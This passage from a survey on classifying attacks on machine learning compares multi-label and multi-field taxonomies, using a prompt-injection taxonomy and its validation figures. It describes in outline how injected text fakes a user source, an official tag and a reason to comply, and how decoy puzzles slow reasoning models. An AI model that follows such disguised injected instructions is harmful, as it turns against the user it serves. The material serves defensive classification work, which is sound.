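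Repeated listing, as in NIST's index, puts the attack under both headings, so readers can find it under either one. This works well for a reference book but poorly for incident records, because the totals include some incidents twice and a reader can't tell whether an incident did both kinds of damage.

### Several labels for one attack

A taxonomy can also give each attack every label that fits. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK: PIAtlas*, do this for prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction to follow. They classify only how the attacker constructs the text. Their six classes correspond to six things an attacker can change while making the same request:

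- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how easily a filter can read it
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation it describes
- the form of response it demands

One attack in the collection contains a message written as if it came from the user. The attacker puts the message in a tag that makes it look like an official notice and adds a step for the model to complete before the user's task. The attack therefore gets three labels, one each for the reason to comply, the apparent source and the instruction.

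Damianakis and Psounis label pieces of text rather than whole attacks. If two definitions fit the same piece, the annotator asks which of the six things the words change. Disguised wording is the only class that can share a piece with another, so a piece usually has one label, though an attack can have several. Landwehr and colleagues' scheme may need the same approach, since Howard and Longstaff suspect that its designers would classify only the individual parts of an attack.

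Among 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, 38.3% had a single class. A scheme that allows one category per attack would have dropped at least one label from each of the other 61.7%. But the combinations were manageable, since 77% of templates had one or two classes and none had more than five.

A language model labelled these templates and 4,000 others, quoting the words that justified each label. To check the results, the first author labelled 300 of the 8,663 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels had an F1 score of 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 more detailed techniques. F1 combines wrong and missing labels into one number:

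F1 = 2 × matching labels / (2 × matching labels + extra labels + missing labels)

If the author gives an attack two labels and the model gives the same two plus one more, F1 is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. The overall score pools the labels from all 300 records.

An F1 score of 0.97 is high, but it isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.97 because F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement. The class for the instruction itself is so common that a labeller could often be right by choosing it carelessly. The first author also helped design the taxonomy, so the comparison doesn't show how well people who weren't involved in the design would apply it.

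The rule for adding a class is stricter than in most taxonomies. A new class must meet four conditions:

1. It works through a mechanism that no existing class covers.
2. It can't be treated as a technique within an existing class.
3. It appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents.
4. It has a type of defence that differs from those of the other classes.

This rule, applied to attacks on machine learning in general, would treat two of the five cases differently. Sponge examples would qualify for a class separate from attacks that cause errors, because they work by using up computation, several research teams have demonstrated them, and limits on computation are a distinct defence. Poisoning for privacy easily meets the third condition but does not clearly meet the fourth, because its main defence, differential privacy, is also the main defence against membership inference.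 It would therefore become a technique within a class of attacks that expose training data.

Multiple labels work here partly because they all describe the wording of the attack. Damianakis and Psounis leave out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. If someone hides a decoy puzzle in a web page to slow a reasoning model down, the labels describe the decoy's wording but not the slowdown. Labels from several axes would be harder to interpret. An incident tagged "training data", "queries" and "privacy" could be poisoning meant to breach privacy or ordinary membership inference, which also uses queries to learn about training data.

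### One main class and separate fields

Separate fields remove that ambiguity by recording which question each label answers. Howard and Longstaff divide an attack into five fields and offer a fixed list of values for each:

| Field | Example | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Script or program | 8 |
| Vulnerability | Configuration | 3 |
| Action | Copy | 11 |
| Target | Data | 7 |
| Unauthorised result | Disclosure of information | 5 |

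An analyst has to learn only 34 values, but they allow 8 × 3 × 11 × 7 × 5 = 9,240 combinations. Many of these make no sense, as Howard and Longstaff acknowledge for pairs of actions and targets. The 284 attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues collected could fill at most about 3% of the combinations, so an analyst would learn very little from seeing which ones were empty.

Even a smaller scheme with four fields (insertion, activation, damage and injured party) and four values per field has 256 combinations, or about one for each of those 284 attacks. If an attack can violate any mix of the four properties, the damage field has 15 possible values and the total rises to 960. Researchers can still compare one or two fields at a time, as Truong-Le and colleagues did with insertion and activation.

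Filling in separate fields also takes information that investigators may not have. Daigle (2001), in *An Analysis of the Computer and Network Attack Taxonomy*, examined Howard's taxonomy for the US Air Force and judged it satisfactory, but found that the organisations that collect security information record only some of what it requires. A victim may know that a model leaked a record but never learn whether somebody poisoned the training data.

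Of the four remedies, Truong-Le and colleagues' combination of one main class and separate fields loses the least information about the five attacks. The main class keeps totals consistent and makes one team responsible for each attack. The separate fields, some of which accept several values, record when a backdoor is planted and when it is triggered, as well as the different parties that membership inference can harm. Only the main class should be compulsory. The other fields should allow "unknown" so that analysts don't have to guess.
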